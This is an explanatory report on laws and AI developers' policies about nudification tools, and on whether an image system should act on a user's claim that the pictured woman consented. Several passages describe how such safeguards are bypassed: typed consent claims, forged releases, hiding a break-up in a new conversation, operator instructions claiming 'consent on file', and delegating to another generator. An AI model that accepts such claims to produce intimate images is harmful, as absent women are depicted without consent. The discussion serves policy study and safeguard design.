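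Reasonable steps include looking at what customers do after they pass a check. If one account uploads photographs of 40 women in a week and claims that all of them agreed, the operator doesn't need to investigate each claim to see that something is wrong. Suspending the account would be reasonable, as would refusing a user who first writes "she doesn't know" and then tries again with "she's fine with it".

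Someone who releases a model for people to download has fewer options, because after the download they can't ask the user for a recorded statement or suspend an account. A licence that says "only use this with consent" doesn't even make users confirm that they have it. If the developer trained the model specifically to undress people, they had to take any reasonable steps before releasing it, and the only effective one may have been not to release it.

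An operator with rigorous checks might be fooled by a forged video and still establish the defence by proving that it took all reasonable steps. The tick-box company could be guilty even if all its customers had told the truth, because it left its tool open to people who would lie.

The maximum sentence in the Crown Court is three years' imprisonment, six times the current maximum for creating a single image. Magistrates can try the offence too, and can impose a prison term within their general limit. Either court can impose a fine instead of prison or in addition to it. The rules for registered sex offenders can also apply to an offender, but only if the sentence is at least 12 months in prison.

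Section 66I extends the offence to what British citizens and companies do abroad, so a company registered in Bristol would still be covered if it rented servers in Iceland. An American company outside this rule could argue that it had done nothing in England, and the prosecution would have to show that it supplied its service there.

### Hosts, investigators and company officers

Section 66J provides defences for people who make or supply a generator to investigate or prevent crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom (the communications regulator) and those who assist its online safety work. It doesn't mention academic research. A researcher who builds an undressing model to study it, and who isn't helping one of these bodies, might have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence by showing that nobody else could use the model.

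Section 66K protects internet services that carry or store other people's material. The part about storage matters most for websites where users share AI models. Such a site commits no offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes or blocks access to it after finding out. The exemption doesn't apply if the user was acting under the site's authority or control.

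An uploader's assurances don't extend this protection. Suppose he labels his file "undressing model, for consenting couples only". Even if the site believes him, anyone there who reads the label knows that the file is a generator, because a tool for making consensual images still counts as one. The site then has to remove the file promptly or lose the exemption. It might still argue that it had not supplied the file "for use" as a generator, or that it had taken all reasonable steps, but the label wouldn't help either argument much.

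The exemption also covers only storage and transmission. A site that lets visitors upload a photograph and run the model on the site's own computers is offering a service of its own. The tick-box company can't use section 66K at all, because it built the tool.

Under section 66L, a director, manager or similar officer is guilty along with the company if the company committed the offence with that person's "consent or connivance". Consent here means the officer's agreement to what the company did, not the consent of the person pictured. Connivance roughly means knowing about it and letting it continue. If the head of safety warns a director that the undressing feature relies only on a tick-box to check consent, and the director replies "leave it, it's popular", the director could go to prison. An officer who knew nothing about the feature is not guilty under this section, even if their ignorance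 was careless.

Under the senior-manager rule in section 250, a manager's guilt can instead make the company guilty. Prosecutors need that rule less under section 66I, where liability depends on how a reasonable person would see the product and what steps the company took.

### What the European Union means by consent

The European Union goes further by defining consent in the rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the EU's AI Act to add a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic intimate material of an identifiable person unless that person has consented. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and given for "that generation or manipulation".

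A requester's assertion doesn't meet this definition, because the consent has to come from the person depicted. Even that person's own agreement may not meet it. If a woman agrees because her boyfriend has threatened to leave her, she hasn't agreed freely. If nobody has told her that a website will make the image and keep her photograph, she may not be informed. If she rolls her eyes and says "whatever", her consent is neither unambiguous nor explicit.

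The requirement that consent be "specific" may be the AI Act's greatest difference from English law. Section 66G accepts general consent, but the AI Act requires the woman's consent to "that" generation. An operator could argue that consent to a clearly described series of pictures is specific enough, but blanket permission would be much harder to defend.

Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, adds that publishing a photograph isn't consent to a sexual image made from it, and that labelling the image as fictional doesn't make up for a lack of consent. The ban also covers audio, so cloning a woman's voice to make a realistic sexual recording would require her explicit consent.

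In other ways the EU ban is narrower than the British offence. The *recitals*, the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning of an EU law, limit it to pictures that reveal intimate parts, such as the genitals or exposed female breasts, or that show sexually explicit activity. The ban wouldn't cover many of the Grok pictures of women in bikinis, though an English court might treat a picture of someone in underwear as intimate. The ban also excludes cartoons, as well as edits that don't increase the nudity, such as brightening an existing nude. Doctors may also use AI to make intimate images for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, for example in an emergency, if they comply with medical and data-protection law.

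### When a system breaks the EU ban

The AI Act distinguishes between a *provider*, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses one. The company with the tick-box is a provider, and a film studio that uses another company's image generator is a deployer. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so if a man makes a picture of his girlfriend at home, his conduct is mainly a matter for his country's criminal law.

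Article 5(1a), as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), sets out two ways a provider can break the ban. The prohibited generation can be the system's intended purpose, or it can be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The example company would say that its intended purpose is to make pictures of people who consent, which the Act allows. But the AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes the provider's instructions, adverts and sales material, so a regulator could check the claim against those. If the site invites men to "undress any girl", few people will accept its tick-box as evidence that it intended to serve only willing couples.

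Even an operator that sincerely wants to serve only customers who have the depicted person's consent has to do more than take their word for it. Recital 12 provides that safeguards for systems intended to produce intimate material should include means for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A box ticked by the requester records only the requester's claim that this person consented. A recital can't create an obligation on its own, but regulators and courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and this one strongly suggests that a tick-box is not enough.

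The inadequate-safeguards condition applies even if an operator never intended to make such pictures. An outcome is *reproducible* if people can get it repeatedly, rather than once through a freak error, and without "significant technical modification" of the system. Typing "she's fine with it" is certainly not a significant modification, though retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably would be.

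A general image service that normally refuses to undress people, but makes an exception when the user claims consent, would have trouble calling its safeguard adequate. Its filters might catch every request without the claim, but anyone can make the claim. The operator can easily foresee that the exception gives users a simple, repeatable way to obtain non-consensual pictures.

Recital 12 lists measures that providers could use, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection, and a way for people to report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because the state of the art can advance, a check that was acceptable in 2026 could become inadequate once competitors have something better or requesters have learned to fake what it requires.

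The provider doesn't have to prevent every prohibited picture. It doesn't breach the ban merely because a user defeats strong safeguards with an unusual method, but it should fix the weakness once it notices it or someone reports it. The recital allows for differences in how companies release their systems. A company that runs its model through a website can monitor misuse and change its filters quickly, while one that has published its model for download can't recall the copies.

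The table shows how the British and European tests apply to four services, assuming that the EU service is a provider and that no special defence applies.

| Service | Section 66I | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing website where the requester ticks a consent box | A generator, and the defence should fail because the company could have done more | Prohibited, because the box collects nothing from the depicted person |
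| Service that verifies each depicted person and records her explicit consent to the picture | A generator, but the operator may prove the defence | Probably allowed if the checks are reliable and the operator corrects misuse |
| General image service that refuses all nude pictures of real people | Probably not a generator if the refusals work | Allowed if the safeguards are adequate and the operator keeps them so |
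| General image service that makes an exception when the user claims consent | Arguably a generator, and the defence would probably fail | Probably prohibited, because anyone can make the claim |

### A deployer's honest mistake

Neither condition for providers depends on what anyone believed about a particular woman, but belief may matter for deployers. Under Article 5(1a), a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". Under the recitals, accidental generation isn't covered. If a clothes shop asks for a picture of a model in a swimsuit and the system removes the swimsuit, the shop has not broken the ban by using the system.

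Suppose instead that a film studio makes a nude picture of an actress after her agent wrongly says that she agreed. The studio wanted a nude picture, but not a non-consensual one. If "such material" means intimate material made without consent, the studio can argue that making such material was never its purpose. On that reading, an honest mistake could protect a deployer even if the mistake was unreasonable, and the deployer would be better off than a defendant under section 66E.

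A regulator could answer that the purpose concerns the kind of picture, and that whether consent existed is a separate question of fact. The studio's reading would allow any business to escape by saying it had trusted someone, and would make the demanding definition of consent much less useful. But recital 12 refers to using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating non-consensual intimate material", which supports the studio's reading, so the text leaves room for both.

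The European Commission's 2 December press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, announced draft guidelines on how the bans work. The Commission is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. Such guidelines are useful to companies, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Who enforces the EU ban, and at what cost

National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI. People can complain to them or, according to the Commission, go directly to court. To fine a company, an authority has to establish the breach. In practice the company will have to show records that its safeguards work, since it can hardly claim that they "demonstrably" do without any.

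The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is whichever figure is *lower*. A small undressing website with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. That may not deter its owner, but the ban also makes it unlawful for the site to offer the system in the EU.

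On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were dealing with such apps. If app stores and search engines remove these tools, a website with a tick-box may lose its customers long before a regulator examines the box.

### Data protection and proof of consent

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already had a rule about proving consent. Under Article 7(1), a *controller* that relies on a person's consent to process their data must be able to show that the person consented. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. For an image website, that will often be the operator. A recognisable photograph is personal data, and so is a nude picture made from it.

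The tick-box company can demonstrate that a user ticked a box, but not that the woman depicted consented. Under the GDPR, a controller can't rely on consent it can't demonstrate, even if the woman did agree and the company reasonably believed the user.

In *Orange Romania* (2020), the Court of Justice considered a phone company that had kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on a clause in their contracts recording that they had agreed. The court held that such a contract couldn't demonstrate valid consent if the company itself had ticked the box beside the clause before the customer signed. Those customers had at least signed a contract, whereas the woman in the uploaded photograph may never have seen the website.

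An operator might try to avoid Article 7(1) by relying on another of the GDPR's legal grounds for using the photograph, such as a company's *legitimate interests* where these outweigh the effect on the person. A company's interest in selling nude pictures seems very unlikely to outweigh the subject's interest in not appearing in one. Even if it did, the AI Act would still require explicit consent before the company made the picture.

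The GDPR also exempts people who process data for purely personal purposes, but not companies that provide them with the means to do so. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on consent is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The United Kingdom kept Article 7(1) in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a British operator must also be able to prove consent.

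The duty to demonstrate consent also limits how much an operator can delete to protect privacy. The operator could delete the copy of the woman's passport, but it would have to keep a record of what she agreed to.

### Minnesota and pictures made with consent

Minnesota's law, House File 1606, reportedly bans nudification whether or not the depicted person consents. If so, an operator's belief that a woman agreed would be irrelevant, whether it rested on a requester's word or on a notarised statement from the woman herself. A prosecutor or regulator wouldn't have to prove that she objected.

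A 2025 version of the legislation would have prohibited people who own or control websites, apps and other software from letting users nudify pictures of identifiable people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Erin Maye Quade, the state senator who sponsored it, argued at the time that the existence of such images was harmful, not only their distribution.

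xAI has challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A judge refused to grant a *temporary restraining order*, a short-term order that would have blocked enforcement while the court looked at the case more fully. A company has to meet a demanding test to obtain one, so the refusal doesn't mean that the law is constitutional.

xAI's own terms already forbid users to undress real people, which might seem to leave the company with little to complain about. But a contractual rule against users is different from a legal duty that the company breaks whenever its filter fails. The British defence of reasonable steps and the EU's allowance for adequate safeguards both protect a careful operator from that result.

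The main free-speech objection is *overbreadth*. American courts can strike down a law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately prohibit. Sexual images of consenting adults are generally protected speech unless they are legally obscene. A woman might want a nude picture of herself, a couple might make one together, and an actress might sign a contract for a digital nude double. If the Minnesota law prohibits all of these, it restricts a good deal of harmless expression.

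The state can reply that these uses are rare compared with the abusive ones, and that overbreadth must be substantial. Research on undressing websites and public image requests gives this reply some support, but none of the studies measured how often the depicted person had consented. Maye Quade also argued that the legislation regulated conduct, not speech. That argument is stronger for a tool that only undresses people than for a general image service, because making a picture is usually a form of expression.

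Minnesota's best argument for a complete ban may be that an exception for consent would be easy to abuse. If the law allowed nudification with consent, websites would add a tick-box, users would tick it, and regulators would have to find the women in the images to learn which users had lied.

The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned computer-generated images that appeared to show child sexual abuse, partly because prosecutors might have trouble telling them from real photographs. The court held that the government can't ban lawful speech simply because it resembles unlawful speech. xAI could argue that the same principle protects consensual nudes. The state could answer that the images in *Ashcroft* might involve no real child, whereas every picture its law covers shows a real, identifiable person who may be harmed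 if the user is lying about consent.

In *State v Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied the strictest test for limits on speech and still upheld the state's earlier law against sharing intimate images. The decision shows the state has a strong interest in protecting people from this kind of abuse. But the law applied only when the person depicted hadn't consented, so the decision doesn't establish that a state may prohibit images that person consented to.

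EU lawmakers defended their own ban on similar grounds. Recital 14 in the Official Journal of the European Union calls the ban a justified and closely tailored limit on free expression, partly because it excludes pictures made with the depicted person's consent. Minnesota can't make that argument if its law has no such exclusion. xAI could cite the European and British rules as evidence that a state can protect people by making operators responsible for checking consent, without banning consensual pictures.

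That comparison helps xAI only to a limited extent. Neither the EU nor the UK lets an operator rely on the user's word alone. The European ban has been in force for only a few days, so there is no record yet of whether its consent checks work. An American court could also leave the Minnesota law in place but refuse to enforce it against a service that had obtained reliable consent. The operator would then need evidence from the depicted person.

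## Should an AI system act on a user's claim that the subject agreed?

An operator has to decide how its system will respond to "she's my girlfriend and she's fine with it" before a court or regulator gets involved. The law limits the operator's options but doesn't determine which one to choose. An operator can lawfully refuse every request for a nude picture, including those from couples who have both agreed. In a country that punishes only sharing, its system might also lawfully make a picture that the woman would hate. *Law-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that obey the law, but even such an agent couldn't observe whether she agreed, and whether the request is lawful often depends on that.

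### What the developers' rules say

AI companies publish two kinds of rules about sexual images of real people. A *flat ban* applies whether or not the person agreed, so the user's claim of consent makes no difference. A *consent-based rule* forbids only non-consensual images, so someone must decide whether the claim is true.

Grok's developer now bans sexualized edits of real people outright. An earlier acceptable-use policy from xAI prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The current policy, which carries the name SpaceXSI, also forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, quotes the clause from a version dated 14 August 2026. The clause has no exception for consent, though a user could argue that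 it doesn't apply to a willing woman, because the policy lists these acts among the ways of violating a person's privacy or right of publicity.

X had restricted Grok itself in January, first by limiting image editing to paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It then stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this change also applied to paying users. X blocked generating new pictures of this kind only where they are illegal. The charity SWGfL welcomed the changes in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, but objected that they came after the abuse and left victims to depend on platforms' goodwill.

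OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "non-consensual intimate content". They also forbid using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". On their own, these rules would allow a man to make a nude picture of his girlfriend if she wanted it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, treats sexual deepfakes of real people as violations of the company's policies and mentions no exception for people who agreed. The image generator's safeguards check the request before generation begins. A separate monitor then examines the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture, and can block the result.

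OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is harm minimisation, which includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", a description that fits the woman in the photograph even though she isn't the user.

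A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. A model can learn a lot about the requester from this context, but it is poor evidence of what his girlfriend wants, because he supplied it.

None of these values determines whether a model should believe the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

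In the version published a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) promised "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, even as it explored allowing erotica for adults. It also told models to assume that users had the rights and permissions to provide any content they wanted translated, summarised or reformatted, but only if the model added no new forbidden material. A system that undresses a woman in a photograph does add such material, because it has to invent her body. A user may also have the right to upload a holiday photograph of a woman without having her consent to a nude one.

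Anthropic deals with unverifiable claims more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Since Claude usually can't confirm who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across the group. Anthropic accepts that a user who gives false context is partly responsible for any harm, but it also wants Claude to refuse some high-risk tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the help. The constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions includes sexual images of children but not intimate images of adults, which are left to judgement. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is stricter and forbids sexually explicit content with or without consent.

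Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models, combined the two approaches in the policy it adopted in July 2025. The policy prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery and, separately, any content relating to sexual acts. Under those rules, a woman's consent might matter for a simple nude but not for a sexual scene.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

A company's rules don't show how its system behaves when someone claims consent. For the Images 2.5 system card, OpenAI tested its safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, one version of the model showed the user a forbidden image for 0.52% of the prompts and the other for 1.04%, compared with 2.07% for the previous generator. The differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that the prompts were deliberately challenging, so the figures don't represent ordinary use.

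The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones, and OpenAI reports no results for requests that include a claim of consent. Such a claim could conceivably affect the monitor's decision, because OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about the intent behind a prompt, and "undress her, she's fine with it" might seem less malicious than "undress her".

Neither the card nor the companies' rules described above include a test of how a system responds when a user claims the subject consented. A useful test would submit the same photograph and instruction with and without the claim, then try more elaborate versions of the claim, such as a forged release. Researchers would need consenting volunteers or invented faces, since asking for a nude picture of an unwilling person can itself be an offence. They would also need OpenAI's permission to test its systems, because its usage policies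 prohibit "unsolicited safety testing".

### Refusing whatever the user says

If an AI system acts on a user's false claim that the subject agreed, the user gets the image and the subject, who isn't there to contradict the claim, is harmed. Honest and dishonest users can type the same words, so a system that has only those words can't help one and refuse the other.

In the earlier hypothetical, where about 14% of the claims were true, a system that accepted them all would make about six non-consensual pictures for every consensual one. Even if 60% of the claims were true, it would make two non-consensual pictures for every three consensual ones. A human retoucher who knew this would surely stop relying on customers' claims of consent.

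Acting on a false claim of consent also does more harm than refusing a true one. A couple who are refused lose a picture that they could probably take with a phone instead. If the system acts on a boyfriend's lie, his girlfriend appears in a nude picture she never agreed to, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Refusing all such requests also removes his reason to lie, because claiming that she agreed would not get him the picture.

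But refusing every such request also blocks images that women did agree to. The rule is meant to protect a woman's control over her sexual image, yet it gives her no way to exercise that control through the system. It may also lead couples to use undressing websites that keep their photographs and don't check anything. A defender of refusal can reply that the woman loses only the use of one tool and can still pose for a photograph. That is a fair answer for most couples, but it is less convincing for people whose work or art depends on altered images.

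An adult performer, for example, might want to place herself in a setting she can't afford to film in. An artist might want to rework a nude study with a model who has agreed to it, and a film studio might need a digital nude double for an actress. An illustrator who only needs a reference pose can use an invented figure, but the performer can't, because her customers are paying to see her.

Nobody has measured how many requests come from such people, so it is hard to say how much they lose. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) describes a similar worry about pornography. Platforms have removed large amounts of content, and performers fear that new British restrictions could criminalise consensual material. Those restrictions are not about AI systems refusing requests, but the commercial incentive is similar, because refusing a request or deleting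 content is cheaper than finding out who agreed.

### Taking plausible claims at face value

One view is that an AI system should accept a user's claim that the subject agreed, because most services couldn't operate if they demanded proof of everything their customers told them. A solicitor writes a letter based on the client's account of a dispute, and a removal firm doesn't ask for the receipt for the sofa. If the customer was lying, people mainly blame the customer. Similarly, a man who invents his girlfriend's consent has wronged her, and under English law he has probably committed an offence just by requesting the image. Demanding proof from everyone would treat honest couples as suspects and make them hand over private information.

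Supporters of acting on a user's claim of consent don't have to think the system should accept every claim. It could still refuse a user who says that a famous singer agreed, or who contradicts himself. Supporters can also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on what users say in many other situations, because a system that disbelieved everyone would be nearly useless.

OpenAI took users' word about consent in its Sora video app. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn photographs of friends and family into videos after attesting that the people pictured had consented. The app blocked sexual material and limited these videos more strictly than those made with "characters", the feature through which the person shown had given permission directly. OpenAI therefore relied on an unverified claim only where a lie would do comparatively little damage.

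The comparison with other services is weaker than it seems. Professionals usually rely on clients for facts about the clients' own affairs, and somebody can often correct a mistake. If the solicitor's letter is wrong, the other side can write back. But a surgeon doesn't accept a husband's word that his wife has agreed to an operation. A nude picture is much less serious than surgery, but it also concerns an absent person's body and is hard to undo.

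Blaming a user who lied also does little for the woman pictured, and the operator knew in advance that some users would lie. Checking whether a claim is plausible catches only careless liars. "She's my girlfriend" is plausible and easy to claim, and an ordinary photograph of an unknown woman contains nothing to contradict it. Trusting the user is a poor default for a request to undress her, though it is a sensible one for a request to change the background of her picture, where a false claim would probably do her no harm.

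### Waiting for the depicted person to confirm

A third approach is to make the picture only after the woman has agreed to it herself. A couple who both want the picture can still have it, and the person it affects most gets to decide. This approach also fits the European requirement of explicit consent to the particular image far better than trusting the requester does.

An operator could also keep the woman involved after she agrees, as Sora's characters feature did by showing people even the drafts other users had made of them. For intimate images, the operator could go further by sending the finished picture only to her and letting her decide whether to share it.

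An AI model can't confirm the subject's consent by itself, because it has only the conversation, and the requester controls what goes into that. If he uploads a screenshot in which his girlfriend appears to say yes, the model can't check that either. Until the operator builds a separate way of reaching her, a system that requires confirmation has to refuse him. Supporters of refusal and supporters of confirmation therefore agree that a system should refuse today if it has only his word, but they disagree about whether operators should build a way to ask the subject.

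People who favour refusal doubt that operators should seek confirmation from the subject, because of the risks of coercion, unwelcome messages and leaked records. Supporters of confirmation can answer that a couple who can't use a careful service may use a careless one. The strength of that answer depends on how many couples would switch and how well the careful service protected its records.

### When the user says "this is me"

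A woman who asks for a nude picture of herself has the strongest case against a flat refusal, because there is no absent person to protect. She might want to see how a planned tattoo would look across her chest, or to make a self-portrait after a mastectomy. If she is who she says she is and nobody is pressuring her, her request is good evidence of her consent.

The claim "this is me" is also unverified. A man can upload a colleague's photograph and type those words. If a system refused "she's fine with it" but accepted "this is me", users would quickly learn to make the second claim.

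Identity is much easier to check than an absent person's wishes, though. The operator can ask for a live face match without contacting anyone else. Combined with a request from her own account, a match is fairly strong evidence that she wants the picture, though it can't rule out that an abusive partner is forcing her to ask. The operator would also need to verify her age, because a child might claim to be an adult. An operator that can make these checks has a good reason to allow self-portraits before it allows pictures of anyone else.

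Users may also say "she isn't real, I made her with AI". If that were true, there would be no one whose consent was needed. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark to pictures from its generator, which might help to show where an upload came from. But a watermark can't prove that the woman is invented, because an AI-edited picture of a real woman may carry one too.

### The running example, with two variations

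The table applies each position to the man who uploads his girlfriend's photograph, and assumes that the service would otherwise make nude pictures.

| What the system receives | Refuse whatever the user says | Trust plausible claims | Wait for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She's my girlfriend and she's fine with it" | No picture | Picture | No picture until she agrees |
| The same claim, after he mentions that they have broken up | No picture | No picture, because the claim is now doubtful | No picture, and perhaps no message to her |
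| The claim, plus an operator's instruction that consent is on file | No picture | Picture, unless something suggests that the instruction is false | No picture unless the system can check her record |
| A record of her own agreement to this picture, from a source he can't alter | No picture | Picture | Picture |

A refusal should be short and shouldn't accuse him of lying, since he may well be telling the truth. "I don't make nude pictures of real people" is better than "you haven't shown that she agreed", which invites him to come back with a forged release. The system could offer to change the background or to draw an invented adult who doesn't resemble her. It shouldn't write him a prompt for another image generator. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Model Spec prohibits its models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

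#### A break-up

In the first variation he writes, "we broke up last week, but she agreed to this in the summer". Her earlier agreement may still count, because English law recognises general consent given in advance. But he hasn't said that she still agrees. She may have changed her mind since the summer, and he may now want to humiliate her. Even a system that normally trusts users should refuse.

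If he then writes "actually, we're back together and she's fine with it", the system should read that message alongside the earlier one. But he can start a new conversation and leave out the break-up. A policy of trusting plausible claims therefore perversely lets him get the picture by hiding the break-up, when he would be refused if he were candid about it.

Asking the subject to confirm that she agreed isn't straightforward either. A message telling her that her former boyfriend wants a nude picture of her could be a form of harassment, and the operator would be delivering it for him. The operator would do better to refuse without contacting her.

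#### Consent on file

Many businesses build services on another company's model and give it standing instructions. This report calls such a business the operator (OpenAI's documents use "developer"). In the second variation, the operator's instruction is "everyone pictured on this platform has consent on file, so make the images users request".

An operator's assurance can be better evidence than a user's. The model's developer may know who the operator is and have a contract with it, and the operator may hold signed documents. But the owner of an undressing website can also write that consent is "on file", and he earns money from every picture. The model cannot distinguish the two businesses by the instruction alone, and the instruction doesn't specify what the subject agreed to.

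According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override the company's firmest rules with such an instruction. Under its usage policies, however, OpenAI may grant a particular partner an exception after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. The only example it gives concerns national security and law enforcement, so it is unclear whether an adult platform could get an exception. The procedure is sensible because OpenAI's staff can ask to see an operator's records, while a model that receives one sentence about them usually can't.

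A platform that has verified its performers is in a much better position than a general image service, because it has confirmed their identities and ages and can contact them. But a performer who agreed to appear in filmed scenes has not agreed to synthetic ones by doing so. The strongest case is a performer who logs into her own verified account, passes a live face match and asks for a picture of herself, because the platform then has her identity, age and request directly from her.

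If a subscriber asks for a nude picture of the same performer, the platform needs her permission for that kind of request. General permission could be enough in England, but in the EU she would probably have to approve each request or a clearly described series. The platform's software could check for her permission each time and block the request if it found none. The subscriber couldn't change the result by typing that the performer had agreed. The platform could still falsify its records, so the model's developer would need to audit some of them and contact the performers directly.
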